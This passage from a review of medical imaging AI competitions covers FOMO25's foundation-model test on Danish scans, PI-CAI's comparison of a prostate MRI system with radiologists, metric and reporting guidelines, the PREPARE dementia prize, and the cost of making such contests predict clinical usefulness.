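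Programs often lose accuracy at hospitals that supplied none of their training data, so a competition meant to predict usefulness in a clinic needs test patients from several such hospitals. Few competitions have them. Reinke and colleagues examined 249 competitions from 2018 to 2023, comprising 458 tasks, and found that the median data set came from one centre and two scanners. About 70% of the tasks used data from the United States, 1.3% from South America and 1.0% from Africa.

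Clinicians outside the competition often cannot tell whether the test patients resemble their own. For 41% of the tasks the organisers did not describe the people in the data, and for 43% they did not name the scanner. Only 5% had a sufficiently detailed account of the patients' ages. This omission is important because age was the clearest difference between the training and test patients in CADDementia.

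FOMO25 tested programs on scans of patients from one continent after teams had adapted the programs on scans from another. The teams built foundation models, which are networks that first learn from many unlabelled scans, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. A team then adapts the network to a particular task with a few labelled examples. This approach could suit hospitals well because they have many scans and few labels.

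In the main track, every team started from the same 60,529 unlabelled scans. To adapt their models, teams had scans from 21 patients for detecting infarcts (areas of tissue killed by a stroke) and 23 patients for outlining meningiomas (tumours of the brain's lining). These scans came from hospitals in India through Cerebriu, the company that several of CADDementia's winners helped to found. For the third task, estimating age, teams had labelled scans from 200 people in Boston. All the test patients were Danish.

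For each task, the table compares the best entry in the main track with two networks that the organisers trained without unlabelled scans. One learned from the same few labelled patients as the teams, and the other from the Danish practice scans.

| Task | Danish test scans | Best entry | Ordinary network, same labelled patients | Ordinary network, Danish practice scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect infarct (AUC) | 320 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
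| Outline meningioma (Dice score) | 107 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Estimate age (average error, years) | 800 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |

Learning from unlabelled scans helped, and 16 of the 19 models ranked above the ordinary network trained on the same labelled patients. Munk and colleagues also emphasise that the best models beat the network trained on Danish scans, but that network had only 80, 25 and 200 labelled scans for the three tasks, so a hospital with thousands might get a different result. In the open track, where teams could use any data for the first stage, one team reduced the error in estimating age to 6.8 years. The organisers cite this as a sign that ordinary training still works well when labels are plentiful.

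None of the programs was near clinical use. Even the best program's tumour outlines barely overlapped the correct ones, and an age error of 11 years is too large to detect a brain that looks five years too old. The winner of the 2019 age competition had an error of 2.9 years, but it was tested on research scans and trained on thousands of people with known ages. The ranking also depended heavily on the task. The team ashash was best at detecting infarcts but came ninth of ten in the main track because its program almost completely failed at outlining tumours.

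FOMO25 had no dementia task, so it is unclear how well such models would separate AD from other causes of memory loss. But its design would be easy to adapt to dementia. An organiser would need a small labelled group of patients from one set of memory clinics and a larger hidden test group from another.

### Putting radiologists in the contest

A leaderboard shows which program is best but not whether the best one is as good as a doctor. PI-CAI, a competition on prostate MRI, included doctors from the start. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system trained on 9,207 examinations from the Netherlands and tested on 1,000 others from the Netherlands and Norway. The system combined the five best entries, much as DeepISLES did for stroke. Biopsies and at least three years of follow-up showed which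 men had a cancer serious enough to matter.

Sixty-two radiologists from 20 countries read 400 of the test examinations. The system had an AUC of 0.91, compared with an average of 0.86 for the radiologists. When its threshold was set to detect as many cancers as the radiologists did (89.4%), it raised half as many false alarms.

The organisers then compared the system with the reports that hospital radiologists had written at the time for all 1,000 test cases. The system no longer had an advantage, with a specificity of 68.9% against the hospital's 69.0% at the same sensitivity of 96.1%. The hospital radiologists had known the patient's history and could consult colleagues, so the doctors in the first comparison had been at a disadvantage. A dementia competition that gave neurologists only an MRI would have the same flaw, since they normally also talk to the patient and the family.

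The second comparison may in turn make the hospitals look better than they were. Men with a suspicious MRI had a biopsy, while some men with a normal MRI did not, so a cancer that the original radiologist missed was less likely to be found. Follow-up would find many of these cancers but perhaps not all.

In their preregistered study, Saha and colleagues counted the system as no worse than the doctors if its results were at most five percentage points lower. They conclude that the comparison with routine practice did not confirm that the system was no worse. That is odd, because the lower end of their interval for the difference in specificity was four points, inside the margin. Either way, the difference between the system and routine care was very small.

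Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) then gave the system to doctors. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, 61 readers assessed examinations with and without it, at least four weeks apart. Each reader assessed 60 of the 360 examinations.

| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 0.882 | 94.3% | 46.7% |
| Readers with the system | 0.916 | 96.8% | 50.1% |
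| System alone | 0.947 | – | – |

The readers improved with the system's help, especially the less experienced ones, whose AUC rose by 0.053, compared with 0.018 for the experts. But they still did worse than the system on its own, and gained only about half of what they could have gained by following it. PredictND's users in memory clinics had a similar problem.

*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found no clear benefit from a different, commercial program. Six readers interpreted scans from 100 patients and had an AUC of 0.87 with the program and 0.86 without it. The study is small and did not test PI-CAI's program, so the results do not contradict each other. Together they show that a hospital can't assume a prostate program will help its radiologists because another one did.

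Of these competitions, PI-CAI came closest to testing usefulness, but it is also the hardest to copy for dementia. A biopsy settles whether a man has prostate cancer. For dementia, organisers would need molecular tests, years of follow-up or autopsies to confirm the diagnosis, and they would have to decide beforehand which question to test the doctors and programs on.

### Choosing the metric and fixing the rules

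Two sets of guidelines address measures used for ranking that match no decision in a clinic, and rules that can change who wins.

*Metrics reloaded* (2022) is a framework for choosing performance measures. The organiser begins with a structured description of the medical question and the data, called a problem fingerprint. The first step is to decide which of four kinds of problem it is: sorting whole images into classes, labelling every point, finding objects, or finding and outlining each object. The framework then recommends measures for that kind of problem, including calibration measures if the user needs trustworthy probabilities.

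VALDO's lacune task shows why the first step, choosing the question, matters. Locating lacunes is an object-detection problem, but a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has any needs whole images classified. If the organisers had started from the doctor's question, they would have ranked TeamTea first instead of Dawai.

FOMO25 followed the recommendations in *Metrics reloaded* for infarcts and tumours. For age, Munk and colleagues found no standard recommendation and chose their own measures, because *Metrics reloaded* covers predictions of categories, not quantities. The same gap affects much of dementia research, which predicts quantities such as brain age, future test scores and rates of shrinkage.

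Beyond FA ranked entries on diagnosis by plain accuracy, although its classes were unequal. Its training group had 210 normal people, 210 with MCI and 80 with AD. If the test group had the same proportions, a program that never diagnosed AD could still reach 84% accuracy by classifying everyone else correctly.

The other guideline, BIAS, is a checklist for describing a competition, including its data, its reference standard and how it ranks teams. Organisers who complete and publish it before launch cannot change the scoring unnoticed after seeing the entries. Munk and colleagues used BIAS to report FOMO25. They also grouped teams into tiers that the test could distinguish, so that readers would not read too much into exact ranks.

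A published design only helps if the organisers keep to it. Reinke and colleagues found that only 40% of peer-reviewed competitions released their data under the licence the conference had approved. Their group is now revising BIAS and plans to add items on how representative the data are, the patients' characteristics, and other factors that could distort the results. PI-CAI went further than a checklist by registering its study in a public clinical trials database, with its hypotheses and statistical analysis fixed in advance.

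### Prizes for a usable tool

Most competitions end when the organisers announce the ranking. TADPOLE's organisers later found that they could collect only a handful of the entries in a form that others could run. The US National Institute on Aging tried to avoid this with PREPARE, a competition on the early prediction of dementia that started in 2023 with $650,000 in prizes, according to HeroX (2023), one of the companies involved. It had three phases:

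1. Teams proposed data sets that others could use to predict dementia.
2. Teams built programs on the organisers' selection of those data.
3. Ten of the best teams from the second phase spent several months improving their programs.

The last phase shifted the focus from accuracy to making programs fairer and more likely to work for other groups of people, according to DrivenData's *Problem description*. A panel of judges chose the winners. Daley and Moshontz report in *Meet the winners of Phase 3 of the PREPARE Challenge* that the $100,000 first prize went to a team that combined surveys from Mexico, India, the United Kingdom and the United States to predict people's cognitive scores. The runner-up built a demonstration program that estimates risk from a voice recording and marks the hesitations that raised the estimate. Three teams received a further $7,500 each for clear, reusable code.

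In the first phase of the PREPARE Challenge, neuroimaging was among the more common types of data that teams submitted, and one of the five main winners was a set of functional MRI data from ADNI, as Moshontz reports in *Meet the winners of Phase 1 of the PREPARE Challenge*. The second phase had only two tracks, one for speech recordings and one for surveys, according to Wetstone's *Meet the winners of Phase 2 of the PREPARE Challenge*. All ten teams in the final phase came from those tracks, so none of the finished programs reads a brain scan.

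PREPARE therefore tests the staged format but provides no evidence about dementia imaging. Judges in this format can reward clear code and careful testing on new groups, which a leaderboard does not measure, but their verdict is harder to check than a score on hidden data. The finished programs are proofs of concept, and a clinic would still need a manufacturer to turn one into a medical device.

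### What the changes cost

Most people who sign up for a competition never finish, whether it asks for a container or a file of predictions, even though a container takes more work to prepare. FOMO25, which required containers, had 137 registrations, and 30 of those participants, in 18 teams, submitted a final model. CADDementia, which took predictions, also lost about four in five of its registered teams. The median competition in the survey by Reinke and colleagues had 12 teams, which is too few to work out which features of a method raised the score.

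Private test data also leave organisers with work after the contest ends. If they stop running containers, nobody can test a newer program on the hidden data. Beyond FA's public leaderboard is no longer maintained, and its organisers recalculated the final results on their own computers. Only 31% of the competitions in the survey accepted entries after the official end. PI-CAI is an exception. *Primary Outcomes Published in The Lancet Oncology* (2024), an announcement on its website, invites researchers to test new programs on the competition's 1,100 hidden cases.

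The biggest expense is enrolling and testing enough patients. To measure accuracy at each of ten memory clinics to within about seven percentage points, the organisers of a dementia competition would need around 200 patients per clinic, or 2,000 in all, almost six times the size of CADDementia's test set. Wang and colleagues put the price of a blood test for Alzheimer's disease at $200 to $500, so testing everyone would cost between $400,000 and $1 million, excluding scans, staff and computers. FOMO25's prize money was $2,000. PI-CAI did run a study of this size, with European and Dutch funding, sponsorship from Amazon Web Services and the work of 129 people.

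Reinke and colleagues point out that individual organisers have little control over many of these obstacles, such as the laws on sharing patient data.

### Should competitions try to predict usefulness at all?

The opposing view is that all competitions should be insight challenges, which teach researchers about methods, and that clinical usefulness should be tested in clinical trials. There are good arguments for this view.

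A competition meant to show why a method works has to keep everything else the same, while a clinic just wants the best complete program. At the 2025 MICCAI conference, the SSL3D competition restricted teams to two network designs, and its organisers did the final adaptation themselves, so differences in score could be attributed to how teams had used the unlabelled scans. FOMO25, at the same conference, let teams do almost anything, which was closer to practice, but Munk and colleagues admit that they cannot separate the effect of the first stage of training from that of the adaptation, or from a team's effort and computing power.

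Another argument is that a competition cannot measure what happens after the program gives its answer. Twilt's readers were reluctant to follow a system that performed better than they did, and no leaderboard would have predicted how reluctant they would be. PI-CAI's own organisers say a clinical trial is now needed to show whether the system improves hospitals' work or patients' health.

The case for more realistic competitions is that a trial usually tests one program and may take years, so somebody has to choose the program first. The choice can easily go wrong if it is based on data from research volunteers, as later tests of TADPOLE's winner outside ADNI showed. Dementia imaging has no equivalent of PI-CAI. By the time its organisers needed a trial, they had one candidate, a comparison with routine care and a fair idea of how much doctors gain from the program.

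A competition with a realistic test set can also show that no program is worth a trial. For this, the organisers must set a minimum standard, such as the accuracy of the clinic's own doctors or of a blood test, before they see the entries, and be willing to announce that nobody met it. DREAM's organisers did something like this when they named no winner for detecting amyloid.
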